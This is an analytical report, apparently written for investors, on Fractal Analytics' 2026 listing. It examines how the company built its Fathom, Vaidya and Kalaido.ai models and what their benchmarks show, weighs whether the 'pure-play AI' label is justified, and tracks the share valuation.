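Fractal Analytics does not name the four models in that passage. They are probably Kalaido.ai, Vaidya, Fathom-R1-14B and Fathom DeepResearch. Everest Group lists all four among Fractal's AI projects. ICICI Direct lists Kalaido.ai, Vaidya and Project Ramanujan, Fractal's reasoning research programme that produced Fathom-R1-14B.

| Model | What it does | How Fractal made it |
|---|---|---|
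| Kalaido.ai | Creates images from text in several Indian languages | Starting point not stated |
| Vaidya | Answers medical questions and interprets medical images | Further training for version 2.0; starting model not named |
| Fathom-R1-14B | Solves mathematical problems | Further training of a DeepSeek model |
| Fathom DeepResearch | Searches the web and writes reports | Further training of two copies of an Alibaba model |

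The offer material doesn't establish whether Fractal trained Kalaido.ai or the first version of Vaidya from scratch. An investor could easily have assumed that it did so for Vaidya, because HDFC Securities' *Fractal Analytics Limited* (2026), a summary of the red herring prospectus, lists Vaidya as an example of a language model alongside GPT-4 and Claude 3, which OpenAI and Anthropic pre-trained themselves.

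Some Indian companies do train models from scratch. In November 2026 Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched a language model and a speech model that it had pre-trained in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

### Fathom-R1-14B: a $499 improvement to an open model

Fractal's Fathom-R1-14B has 14 billion parameters and builds on work by Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba trained the original model, Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek then trained it to reason like the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Fractal developed Fathom-R1-14B from that version.

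Fractal AI Research's *Fathom R1 14B*, the page that accompanies the free download, explains the further training. The researchers collected about 100,000 mathematical problems from public datasets and used them to train two versions of the DeepSeek model:

- For one version, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to rate each problem's difficulty. They kept about 5,000 harder problems that a model solved in 20% to 70% of attempts, and trained on them in order of increasing difficulty, several times over. This took 48 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip and cost $136.
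- For the other, they chose about 9,500 problems that a model solved in at most 40% of attempts, and trained on the shortest correct solution to each. This took 128 chip-hours and cost $363.

They then merged the two versions by combining their corresponding parameters. The whole process took 176 chip-hours, or less than a day on a machine with eight chips, and cost $499. That price covers only computing time for the successful training runs, not the researchers' pay or what Alibaba and DeepSeek had spent. Fractal also tried adding a stage of trial-and-error learning, but that model cost $967 and scored slightly lower.

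The researchers tested Fathom-R1-14B on two 2025 mathematics competitions for strong school students, AIME and HMMT. They ran each problem 64 times and reported both the average score across attempts and the score using the most common answer to each problem. All models had to finish each attempt within about 16,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

| % correct | AIME, single attempt | AIME, most common answer | HMMT, single attempt | HMMT, most common answer |
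|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 14B model (starting point) | 45.5 | 63.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Light-R1-14B | 51.2 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| **Fathom-R1-14B** | **52.7** | **76.7** | **35.3** | **56.7** |
| OpenAI o4-mini, low effort | 60.2 | 76.7 | 39.1 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 83.3 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

Fractal advertised Fathom as reasoning "at o4-mini level". This is true when comparing the most common answer from repeated attempts, with o4-mini on its low setting, but in single attempts Fathom was 7.5 points behind on AIME. Each competition has 30 problems, so the rise from 63.3% to 76.7% on AIME equals four more problems solved.

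The gain over the starting model is still impressive for $499. It also carried over to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the single-attempt score rose from 54.2% to 59.5% although the training data contained only mathematics. But other teams could get similar results. Light-R1-14B, which another group trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored only 1.5 points lower on each competition.

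Fathom-R1-14B cost $499 to train. Fractal gives the model away under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, although siliconindia's *Fractal Launches Fathom-R1-14B Reasoning Model on DeepSeek for $499* describes it as "priced at just $499". Velamakanni called the model a "proof of concept".

### Fathom DeepResearch: new training methods and a good deal of help from OpenAI

Fractal released a more original piece of research in October 2025. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes a deep research system built from two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. One copy searches the web in many steps, and the other writes a report with citations.

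To train the searcher, the researchers needed questions that a model could not answer from memory. They had two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, search the web and write questions that combined several facts, at least one of them from 2024 or later. A third OpenAI model, GPT-4o, made the clues vaguer, for example by changing "March 2025" to "early 2025". The researchers kept the 4,988 questions that o3 and o4-mini both answered correctly but GPT-4o, without web access, did not.

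The searcher then tried each question five times. The standard training method, GRPO, uses each attempt's score to determine how strongly the model should imitate or avoid that attempt. It subtracts the average of the five scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores differ. If two attempts are right (score 1) and three are wrong (score 0), the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.2, and each wrong one gets about −0.8. If all five are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

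Singh and colleagues changed the method in three ways to deal with this problem:

- They dropped questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time.
- They gave more weight to questions with mixed results when a batch contained few of them.
- If all five attempts failed, they replaced one with an earlier success on the same question, if they had one.

With these changes, the model's accuracy on WebWalker, a test of finding information within websites, rose from 33.8% to 39.0%. Its token use fell from 9,000 per answer to about 5,000.

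In a second stage, the researchers scored the searches as well as the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled each search or page visit as useful or redundant. A correct answer after 20 steps, five of them redundant, scored 0.75 instead of 1, while a wrong answer could score up to 0.4 for useful searching. The model could also get 0.1 for following the required format. The scoring of searches discouraged the model from repeating the same search, a habit that earlier training had encouraged. Accuracy on WebWalker reached 50.0%, compared with 43.2% when the second stage rewarded only the answer and its format.

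The finished search model averaged 52.1% on five search tests. With web access, the original Qwen3-4B averaged 27.5%, GPT-4o averaged 46.5%, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 68.1%. The o3 model also beat Fractal's on every test in the paper.

The writer was trained on 2,500 sample plans and reports by OpenAI's GPT-5. Singh and colleagues tested the complete system on DeepResearch Bench, which rates report quality and checks whether the cited pages support the claims.

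| | Report quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% |
| **Fathom DeepResearch** | **45.5** | **56.1%** |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% |

Fathom's reports scored close to OpenAI's, a strong result for such small models. But more than four in ten citations failed the accuracy check, a serious weakness for a client who relies on the report. Everest Group told investors that the system had scored higher than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. It did score higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but not higher than o3 or OpenAI's deep research system.

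The tests also used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to read each web page Fathom opened and pass on the relevant evidence. A company that ran the two Fathom models on its own computers would still need another model for that job, though it could presumably use one other than GPT-4.1-mini.

### Vaidya 2.0 and its HealthBench score

Three days after its shares began trading, Fractal (2026) announced Vaidya 2.0, a medical model that scored 50.1 on the hard part of HealthBench. It called Vaidya the first AI model to score above 50, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In March, Fractal said Vaidya had also beaten GPT-5.2.

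OpenAI created HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models respond in realistic health conversations. Its hard subset contains 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation that add points for good features of a reply and subtract points for harmful ones. Another AI model checks which criteria the reply meets.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. A reply might earn 10 points for advising an emergency call and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and lose 6 for suggesting an unsafe drug. A reply that advises the call but also suggests the drug gets 4 of the 15 available points, or 27%. The final score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

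OpenAI reported 46.2 for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, 31.6 for o3 and 0.0 for GPT-4o. Vaidya therefore led GPT-5 by about four points. The claim to be first depends on counting only models, because a score of 68 had already been reported for a medical assistant that looks up documents before it answers.

Newer models have surprisingly low scores. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* lists a June 2026 score of 31.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 points below the older GPT-5. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at medicine. A more plausible reason is the length of its replies, since a long reply can meet more criteria. LLM Reference now ranks models by a length-adjusted score, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads its short list with 33.1.

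Vaidya's 50.1 is not comparable with that adjusted figure. Its unadjusted score is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but longer replies could explain some of the difference, and Fractal announced no length-adjusted score. An outsider with suitable access to Vaidya could settle the question by running the test with free software from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*. Even then, a high score would show that Vaidya's replies meet doctors' criteria, which is weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

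Fractal described Vaidya 2.0 as "post-trained" but did not name the model it started from. If it was a strong open model, part of Vaidya 2.0's score is due to that model's developer. The starting model for Fathom-R1-14B is known, so readers can subtract its score to see how much Fractal added.

### Research spending and patents

Fractal said in March 2026 that it invested more than 5% of its annual revenue in AI research and development. In May it put the figure at more than 6%. The two statements seem to refer to different fiscal years. The table combines figures from the draft prospectus, as reproduced by India Infoline, with the FY26 percentage in NiftyTrader's *Fractal Analytics Q4 Results*.

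| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | FY26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (₹ crore) | 115.8 | 142.2 | 143.6 | about 211 |
| Share of revenue | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 6.4% |

Spending rose by almost half in FY26, but as a share of revenue it only returned to about its FY24 level. The totals include spending that Fractal records as an asset, about ₹76 crore in FY26. It recorded the other ₹135 crore or so, 4.1% of revenue, as an expense that year.

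Fractal does not break the total down between its own models and other work, such as developing Cogentiq. It says the money supports basic research, product development and the creation of intellectual property. The Fathom models needed little computing power. Singh and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight H100 chips, and $499 is a tiny part of an annual budget of around $24 million. Most of the budget must therefore have paid for other things, probably mainly the salaries of researchers and product engineers.

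Fractal had 28 registered patents and 38 pending applications on 19 January 2026. The number of separate inventions is probably smaller than the total of 66, because Everest Group counts a patent once for each country in which Fractal filed it and counts later additions to an application separately. Asper.ai holds 18 of the 66, six of them registered. The total excludes Qure.ai's 61 patents and applications.

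A patent can stop competitors from copying an invention, but the number of patents does not show whether clients want the inventions. The Fathom models offer no such protection because Fractal published them for anyone to use, including competitors.

### Skill without much direct income

Fractal's researchers are good at improving existing models on a small budget, and their work on Fathom DeepResearch added useful training methods. A Project Ramanujan team won the AI track of Meta's Hacker Cup, a programming contest, in 2024. Fractal says PiEvolve, its agent for machine-learning research, ranked among the best on OpenAI's MLE-Bench, ahead of agents from Google, Microsoft and Meta. None of this required Fractal to pre-train a large model, so the "four foundation models" are poor evidence that it could compete with the companies that do.

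That may hardly matter to Fractal's clients. A bank or a drug company seldom needs a new model built from scratch, but it may well want an existing one adapted to work better on its own problems and cost less to run. Ruchica S reports in *Why Is Fractal’s Founder Betting on Cheaper AI?* that Velamakanni's shareholder letter compares AI with India's cheap mobile data, where lower prices created a much bigger market. If AI develops in the same way, small specialised models like Fathom could become more useful to clients, and Fractal could charge for adapting them, which would bring in mostly services income.

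Fractal reports no separate revenue for any of the four models. The Fathom models are free, and the public can use Kalaido.ai and Vaidya.ai online. Any licence income from the models would be part of the 3% of revenue that came from licences in the June 2026 quarter. Everest Group says Fractal builds much of its other intellectual property into its services and does not currently license it separately. Research may therefore help Fractal win projects or finish them faster, but the company's accounts do not show how much it helps.

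Vaidya has the clearest route to direct income, because Fractal also offers it to hospitals as Cogentiq Health. If Mumbai's municipal corporation pays to extend its hospital pilot across the city, Fractal will have a large customer for one of its own models.

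## What "pure-play AI company" means

A pure-play company has only one line of business. Investors like such companies because they can bet on one industry without also buying into others. Suppose a group makes a profit of ₹90 crore a year from cement and ₹10 crore from AI. If its AI profit doubles, its total profit rises by only 10%. The same increase would double the total profit of a company that makes ₹10 crore from AI and has no other business. A fall in AI profit would also reduce the pure-play company's total profit by a larger percentage, so its shares are more exposed to both gains and losses in AI.

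Analysts also use pure-play companies to value other businesses. To estimate the worth of a large group's AI division, they look for a listed company that does only that work and use its share price as a guide. This comparison is misleading if the company turns out to do something else.

No law or accounting standard sets the share of revenue that a pure-play company must earn from its main business, though compilers of thematic share indices often require at least half. Deciding how widely to define the business is harder. A company that makes diesel and electric buses is a pure-play bus maker but not a pure-play electric vehicle maker. Fractal's offer documents raise the same problem because they define its business in two ways, one much wider than the other.

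### How the label lost "data" and "analytics"

In the market report that Fractal Analytics paid for, Everest Group calls the company "India's leading pure-play enterprise data, analytics, and AI company". In its chapter on the offer price, Fractal first credits Everest with a shorter phrase, "India's leading pure-play enterprise AI company", and later uses the longer one. The shorter phrase does not appear in Everest's text as Fractal published it.

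The word "first" came from coverage of Fractal's planned listing, not from Everest Group. When Fractal filed its draft papers in August 2025, Outlook Business described it as the first AI-focused firm to seek a public listing, and Zerodha wrote that it aimed to become India's first listed AI company. By February 2026, White & Case and parts of the press had added "pure-play" to the claim, calling Fractal India's first pure-play AI firm to list.

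Others were more careful. ICICI Securities kept "data, analytics" in its description, and Entrepreneur kept "data". Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Fractal, used neither "first" nor "pure-play". Its *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO* (2026) calls Fractal "a global enterprise artificial intelligence (AI) company". In Fractal Analytics' *Transcript of Earnings Call Q4*, Velamakanni begins by saying "Fractal is an enterprise AI company". Fractal Analytics' *Annual Report FY 2025-26* (2026) goes further and calls the company "a global leader in artificial intelligence".

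A journalist who shortens the phrase leaves out words that matter, because data and analytics make up most of the market that Everest describes.

### What Everest Group measured

Fractal engaged Everest Group by a letter dated 6 May 2025, three months before it filed the draft prospectus, according to the chapter that India Infoline reproduces. Fractal's stated purpose was to confirm its understanding of the industry. Everest dated the final version of its report January 2026.

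DAAI is short for data, analytics and AI. Everest divides DAAI services, the work that companies buy from outside firms, into four stages.

| Stage | What the outside firm does | Share of spending, FY25 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Chooses which problems to work on and plans the work | 15.4% |
| Data foundation | Stores, connects and improves the client's data | 42.3% |
| Analytics and AI foundation | Builds and installs models | 24.9% |
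| Analytics and AI adoption | Supplies the assistants, agents and other tools that staff use | 17.3% |

Everest Group estimated the whole market at $143 billion in FY25, almost a third of what companies paid outside firms for digital services. Fractal's revenue was about 0.2% of that market, so "leading" can hardly refer to market share, which Fractal's abridged prospectus lists as "Not applicable".

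Everest also divides the market in a way that is more useful for judging the label, by separating out "core AI-led services", such as advising on AI and building, adjusting and monitoring models. These services came to $46 billion in FY25, only 32.1% of DAAI spending. Everest expects their share to reach 55.4% by FY30.

Everest defines AI broadly. Its "traditional AI" category includes demand forecasting, predictive analytics and even automation that follows fixed rules. Generative AI, which creates text, images or code, accounted for $14 billion, about a tenth of the market.

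Everest does not define "pure-play", either in its text or in a glossary that explains dozens of other terms. The best clue is the way it sorts Fractal's rivals:

- **Product-focused companies:** C3.ai and Palantir
- **Diversified IT service providers:** Accenture, Coforge, Globant, Happiest Minds and Persistent Systems
- **Pure-play DAAI service providers:** Artefact, LatentView, Quantiphi, Quantium, Tiger Analytics and Tredence

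The diversified firms also sell services such as cybersecurity and the installation of accounting and stock-control software. "Pure-play" therefore seems to mean a firm that sells DAAI and little else. Everest compares Fractal with all of these groups but places it in none of them. In its regular rankings, however, Everest has rated Fractal a leader among "Analytics and AI Services Specialists" since 2021, so it already thought well of Fractal before it took the fee for this report.

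Everest compared Fractal with its rivals using the rivals' websites and latest financial reports. That is a sensible way to find out what each firm offers, but few firms publish what share of their work is AI, so the method can't rank them by that share. Everest also warns that it assumed other people's estimates were properly prepared.

At least one of Everest's comparisons overstates Fractal's lead over the market. Everest compared the company's growth of 18.0% a year from FY23 to FY25 with 11.0% for the DAAI market and concluded that Fractal was winning market share. But Fractal's 18.0% is in rupees, which weakened over the period, while Everest sizes the market in dollars. In *Scaling AI-Led analytics, improving unit economics*, Thakkar and Chavan (2026) of the brokerage PL put Fractal's revenue at $246 million in FY23 and $327 million in FY25. That is growth of about 15% a year, still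 faster than the market but by a smaller margin.

People who call Fractal a pure-play AI company may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that it sells nothing outside DAAI, that most of its revenue comes from AI, or that it earns money the way an AI product company does.

### Does Fractal sell anything outside DAAI?

To judge whether the "pure-play AI" label fits Fractal, an investor needs to know what the company sells and roughly how much revenue each item brings in. The offer documents come close to providing this. Fractal reports no revenue from general IT outsourcing, cybersecurity or the other business lines that make a firm "diversified" in Everest's classification.

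Some peripheral parts of Fractal's business are doubtful fits for the "pure-play AI" label. Analytics Vidhya sells courses. Final Mile, which Fractal bought in 2018, specialises in behavioural science and design. Neal Analytics, an American firm that Fractal bought in 2021 for about ₹298 crore, brought in cloud computing work. Thakkar and Chavan report that Fractal later dropped some of Neal's low-margin services, and that Neal's revenue fell from about $25 million to $12 million.

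None of these is big enough to change the answer. The Fractal Alpha segment, which includes Analytics Vidhya, had revenue of ₹90.8 crore in FY26, according to Trendlyne. That is less than 3% of the company's total. Fractal also uses design and cloud skills to build AI systems that people will use, so it seems fair to count most of that work as DAAI.

Fractal is therefore a pure-play DAAI company. That is not a demanding standard, though, because DAAI covers everything from moving a client's old database to training a language model.

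### Does most of its revenue come from AI?

Supporting the "pure-play AI" label would require a split of revenue between data, analytics and AI, with a definition of each. Fractal's abridged prospectus, its chapter on the offer price and the discussion of results in its draft prospectus contain no such split. They break revenue down by segment, industry, region and client size, so investors cannot tell from these documents how much Fractal earned from AI.

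The nearest substitute comes from Thakkar and Chavan, who divide Fractal's work as follows:

| Type of work | Share |
|---|---|
| Commercial functions, or revenue growth management (such as pricing and promotions) | 40% |
| Predictive and prescriptive analytics | 30% |
| Advanced analytics | 10% |
| Others, such as automating billing steps and incoming calls | 20% |

This table mixes techniques, such as "predictive analytics", with problems that clients want to solve, such as "revenue growth management". A team can set the price of shampoo with a neural network, a simple regression or a spreadsheet, and all of that work would go in the top row.

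Predictive and advanced analytics would count as AI under Everest's broad definition, which puts the AI share at 40%. The share exceeds half if at least a quarter of the pricing and promotion work also uses predictive models, as it probably does. The table can't be used to calculate the share under a narrow definition that includes only generative AI. If Fractal had the same mix as Everest's whole market, core AI would bring in about $105 million of its $327 million in revenue. A firm that specialises in AI should have a higher share than the market average, but nobody outside Fractal can tell how much higher.

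A published figure would also depend on how Fractal counted mixed projects. In a ₹10 crore contract to predict which machines in a factory will break down, ₹5 crore might go to cleaning and connecting the data, ₹3 crore to the model, and ₹2 crore to building a screen for the engineers and training them. Fractal could defensibly count ₹3 crore as AI revenue if it classified the work by task, or all ₹10 crore if it classified the contract by purpose.

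Fractal's big healthcare contract further complicates the label. In Fractal Analytics' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Velamakanni says the company is modernising the client's data estate "using AI". Modernising a data estate is data engineering, which makes up 42% of Everest's market. If using AI tools makes this AI work, then almost every software firm will soon be an AI company, since most now write code with AI.

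The claim is plausible under a broad definition, but Fractal has not shown that it is true. It could do so fairly easily by reporting revenue for each of Everest's four stages and explaining how it treats contracts that cover more than one.

### Does it earn money as an AI product company does?

There is better evidence on whether Fractal is a product company, and it clearly indicates that Fractal is not. A product company gets most of its revenue from licences or subscriptions, but licences made up only 3% of Fractal's revenue in the June 2026 quarter. Thakkar and Chavan wrote in February 2026 that a few clients had moved to subscriptions for Cogentiq, and called the amount "very marginal".

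Their figures for Fractal and four listed companies allow a wider comparison.

| | Everest's group | Revenue, FY25 ($ million) | Operating EBITDA margin, FY25 | Revenue per employee, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractal** | none | 327 | 12.7% | $63,000 |
| LatentView | Pure-play DAAI services | 100 | 23.8% | $66,000 |
| Persistent Systems | Diversified IT | 1,409 | 17.2% | $65,000 |
| Coforge | Diversified IT | 1,445 | 16.6% | $67,000 |
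| Palantir (calendar 2025) | Products | 4,475 | 32.2% | $1,014,000 |

Revenue per employee for the Indian firms is the figure for the half-year to September 2025, doubled. Fractal, LatentView, Persistent and Coforge are within about 7% of one another, although only two of them specialise in data and AI. An investor could not tell from revenue per employee alone which of the four carries the "pure-play AI" label. Palantir earns 16 times as much per employee as Fractal.

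### Testing the definitions on other companies

LatentView Analytics makes the word "first" hardest to defend. It is an Indian firm that analyses data for large, mostly American companies, and it listed on the Indian exchanges in November 2021, more than four years before Fractal. It described itself in its prospectus as one of India's leading pure-play data analytics services companies. Everest Group also classes it as a pure-play DAAI provider.

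The description "India's first pure-play AI company to list" depends on a narrow definition of AI for "first" and a wider one for "pure-play". If a pure-play company is one that sells only data, analytics and AI, Fractal qualifies, but LatentView listed before it. Fractal can be first only if "AI" has a narrower meaning that excludes LatentView. Fractal would then have to show that most of its own revenue comes from AI in that narrower sense, and it has published no figure that does so.

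The label depends on AI's share of a company's revenue, so a company can do a lot of AI work without being a pure-play. Accenture, the consulting and IT group, reported about $2.7 billion of revenue from generative and other advanced AI in its year to August 2025. That was roughly eight times Fractal's total revenue but only about 4% of Accenture's, so Accenture isn't a pure-play. The percentage matters mainly to someone buying shares, and a client choosing a supplier might reasonably care more about the $2.7 billion.

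Palantir and C3 AI (C3.ai in Everest's list) sell software platforms and applications. C3 AI is closer to Fractal in size, with revenue of $389 million in its year to April 2025, but about 84% of that came from subscriptions. Both companies pass the test of earning money as a product company does. It is less clear that all of Palantir's revenue comes from AI, because it was selling intelligence agencies software to combine and search data long before it launched its AI platform in 2023. As with Fractal, it is hard to separate Palantir's AI work from its data work.

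Companies that only develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are the easiest to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models and charge for access to them, and would have almost nothing to sell without AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also develops frontier models but earns most of its money from advertising, so it is not a pure-play. Training a frontier model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, and Fractal's much smaller models don't determine whether it is a pure-play either.

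| | Sells only DAAI or AI? | Most revenue from AI? | Earns as a product company does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal | Yes | Likely by a broad definition, but not shown | No |
| LatentView | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Accenture | No | No | No |
| Palantir | Yes | Depends on how one counts its data software | Yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everest separately defines AI software providers as companies whose products would be incomplete without AI. The definition explicitly excludes AI firms that mainly provide services. Everest counts some Fractal products, such as Cogentiq and Asper.ai, in the AI software market, but the company as a whole would not qualify.

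### A firm that changes only its name

A hypothetical firm of 200 statisticians has predicted ice cream sales for 20 years using regression, which fits a formula to past sales, temperatures and prices. It then replaces "statistical forecasting" with "AI" on its website and in its contracts, but its staff, formulas, clients and fees stay the same.

A sound definition should classify a firm the same way before and after it relabels its demand forecasting as AI. If analysts classify firms by what they call themselves, this firm's AI revenue jumps from zero to 100% over a weekend. Under Everest's definition, its AI revenue doesn't change, because demand forecasting already counted as traditional AI. That definition is consistent, but it makes every competent sales forecaster an AI firm, so the label is of little use to investors.

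There may be no good place to draw a single line between what counts as AI and what doesn't. A definition that covers every system that learns from data would include regression, which does so in a simple way. Limiting the term to generative AI would exclude credit scoring, fraud detection and the software that reads X-rays, and most people would call at least the last of these AI. This difficulty is another reason to ask companies for a breakdown of their work and not just a label.

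Fractal differs from the firm in this example because it sells agents that search documents and write answers, which it could not have sold 20 years ago, and spends more than 6% of revenue on research and development. But some of its pricing and forecasting work may have changed less since 2010 than the new vocabulary suggests, though outsiders can't tell how much.

### "No listed companies" with a similar business model

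In its chapter on the offer price, Fractal Analytics wrote that no listed company in India or elsewhere operates "in a similar business model". It gave this statement in place of listed peers' price-earnings and accounting ratios, and supported it by comparing itself with each of Everest's groups.

Fractal says that diversified IT firms sell many other services, hold fewer patents per 1,000 employees and have not reported building generative AI foundation models. Persistent and Coforge do sell a good deal besides AI. But patents and research models do not determine how a company makes money. Like those firms, Fractal mostly charges large foreign clients for the work of staff who are largely in India, and it earns almost the same revenue per employee.

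Fractal argues that the pure-play DAAI firms "primarily operate as services firms", are often strong in only a few industries or functions, and have little AI software of their own. This is the weakest part of its case, because Fractal is primarily a services firm too. It is bigger than LatentView and has more products, but it gets 3% of its revenue from licences, only slightly more than LatentView does, so the two are in the same business. LatentView was also already a listed company when Fractal wrote this.

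Fractal's strongest comparison is with product companies. Palantir and C3 AI sell services mainly to support their software, whereas Fractal sells services on their own. Because of this difference in business model, Palantir would be a poor guide to Fractal's value. Fractal also cites its four foundation models in this comparison, but investors can learn more from them about its research than about its business model.

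In each comparison, Fractal points to a feature that it shares with one of the other groups. Like LatentView, it is more specialised than Coforge, and like Palantir, it has more software than LatentView. Only the combination is unusual, and almost any company is unique if one lists enough of its features. A peer only has to be similar enough to Fractal to help value it.

Everest Group claimed less than Fractal, its client. It called Fractal's position "distinctive" and then compared its capabilities and finances with those of companies in all three groups. Thakkar and Chavan also compared Fractal with peers. For valuation they chose LatentView, Coforge, Persistent and Mphasis, another Indian IT services company. They included Palantir in their tables of revenue and margins but left it out of the valuation tables, which suggests that they value Fractal as a services company.

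In its price-band advertisement, Fractal Analytics rightly warned investors that its lack of listed peers was a risk. It also warned of "intense competition" and of rivals that might copy its AI solutions. Both warnings can be true because many of those rivals are private companies or parts of larger groups. But a company with that many competitors is probably less unusual than its lack of listed peers implies.

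### The best case for the label, and the best case against it

The best defence of the label is that Fractal was doing machine learning long before it was fashionable. If A Junior VC is right, the credit models it built in its early years were machine learning by any textbook definition. It started Qure.ai in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and Everest was already praising its AI work in 2021. The change from "analytics" to "AI" in its descriptions follows a change in how the whole industry talks. Everest renamed its ranking of "Analytics and AI" specialists "Data and AI" in 2025.

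"Pure-play" describes a company's field, not how it charges. A law firm that practises only law is a pure-play legal business, even though it bills by the hour. By that reasoning, Fractal can be a pure-play AI company without selling any licences, and those who object that it is "only" a services firm are reading too much into the label.

The case against the label is that many investors are likely to think an "AI company" earns its money from software, without ongoing labour. India Infoline listed a "platform-led recurring revenue model" among Fractal's advantages over its peers, and attributed the high price of the shares to its position as a pure-play enterprise AI company. "Recurring" is reasonable because clients return to Fractal year after year, but licences bring in too little for the model to be called "platform-led". A private investor with a four-page application form could make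 the same mistake as the brokerage.

The short label also leaves out "data" and "analytics", the two words that make "pure-play" true. An investor who wants a share that rises and falls with AI spending may be buying one that depends just as much on database spending. The two kinds of spending usually go together, because companies have to put their data in order before they can use AI. But a client can modernise its data and then build the AI itself, or buy it from somebody else.

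Regulators have acted against specific factual claims about AI that were much more plainly false. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in machine learning to choose investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim the regulator found to be false.

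Fractal's AI systems exist, and people can download and test some of its models. But the "pure-play AI" label is vague, and readers can take it in a sense that the accounts don't support. Thakkar and Chavan call Fractal one of the largest "pure-play DAAI service providers" in the world. Leaving aside "largest", the description matches what Fractal sells and how it earns its money.

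## The share price and the fear that AI replaces services firms

At the offer price of ₹900 a share, Fractal was worth ₹15,480 crore (₹154.8 billion, or about $1.7 billion), which was 5.6 times its FY25 revenue. The price made sense only if profit grew quickly for years. But by the time Fractal took bids, many investors had begun to fear that AI would hurt companies that sell the work of analysts and engineers.

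### What ₹900 bought

A price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by a year's profit per share. At a ratio of 20, the buyer pays ₹20 for each rupee of yearly profit. Three different ratios circulated for Fractal, all based on the same share price of ₹900.

| Ratio | Calculation | Profit used |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | ₹900 ÷ ₹13.36 | FY25 profit per share, including shares that options could create |
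| 70 | ₹15,480 crore ÷ ₹220.6 crore | FY25 profit of the whole company |
| 109 | ₹15,480 crore ÷ ₹141.8 crore | Twice the profit for the half-year to September 2025 |

The price-to-earnings ratios of 67 and 70 use the same profit but different numbers of shares. In its price-band advertisement, Fractal Analytics gave the first ratio as 67.37, which implies an average of about 165 million shares during FY25. After the offer there were about 172 million shares, including the new ones. The ratio of 70 describes the buyers' purchase better because the profit is split across all of those shares.

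The ratio of 109 is too pessimistic because Fractal earns less in the first half of its fiscal year. Doubling the first-half profit gives ₹141.8 crore for FY26, but the actual profit was ₹286.8 crore. A share price of ₹900 was 54 times actual earnings. That ratio is a little low because a tax benefit raised the profit. Bhat told analysts on Fractal's first earnings call, in March 2026, that the company had recorded a ₹50 crore benefit from past American losses in the December quarter. Without it, the ratio would be 65.

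A buyer in February could also have argued that the price-to-earnings ratio should be 96 rather than 70, because one-off items had raised FY25 profit by about ₹60 crore.

All of these are high. The Nifty 50, an index of 50 large Indian companies, traded at 22.35 times earnings on 3 February 2026. If Fractal's share price stayed at ₹900, its profit per share would have to triple for its ratio to fall from 67 to that level. That would take a little over four years at 30% annual growth, the rate at which Fractal's net profit grew in FY26, or six years at 20%.

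However, the offer price was about 19% below the price in the last private sales. In July 2025 investors had paid ₹5,550 a share, equivalent to ₹1,110 after Fractal gave shareholders four bonus shares for each one held. In dollars the company's valuation fell further, from $2.4 billion to about $1.7 billion, partly because the rupee had weakened and perhaps also because the two totals count options differently.

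### The shares from February to November 2026

Investors bid for 2.66 times the shares on offer, which was enough to sell the issue but left few unsuccessful bidders to buy on the first day of trading. The shares opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange. JM Financial Services gives an opening price of ₹900, which is probably from the other exchange, BSE. Reports also differ on that day's closing price, so prices over the following months are a better guide to how buyers did.

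| Date in 2026 | Price (₹) | Compared with ₹900 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February, opening | 876 | −3% |
| 5 March, close | about 758 | −16% |
| 6 March, early trading | 816 | −9% |
| 5 June, close | 1,004.90 | +12% |
| 10 August, close | about 806 | −10% |

The March figures come from Parth (2026). *Newly Listed IPO Fractal Analytics Announced Q3 FY 26 Quarterly Results* reports that the shares rose 7.68% to ₹816 after Fractal published its first results as a listed company, which implies a close of about ₹758 the day before. The June price comes from *Fractal Analytics Limited (NSE:FRACTAL)* (Stock Analysis, 2026). At that price, anyone who had bought privately in July 2025 was still down 9%.

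By 10 August the shares had lost a fifth of their June price. In between, Fractal had reported that revenue from technology clients was down 22%, which may explain much of the fall. The brokerage Kotak then set a target of ₹1,000, 24% above the latest close, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026). Kotak was the fourth of eight analysts covering the company to expect ₹1,000 or more.

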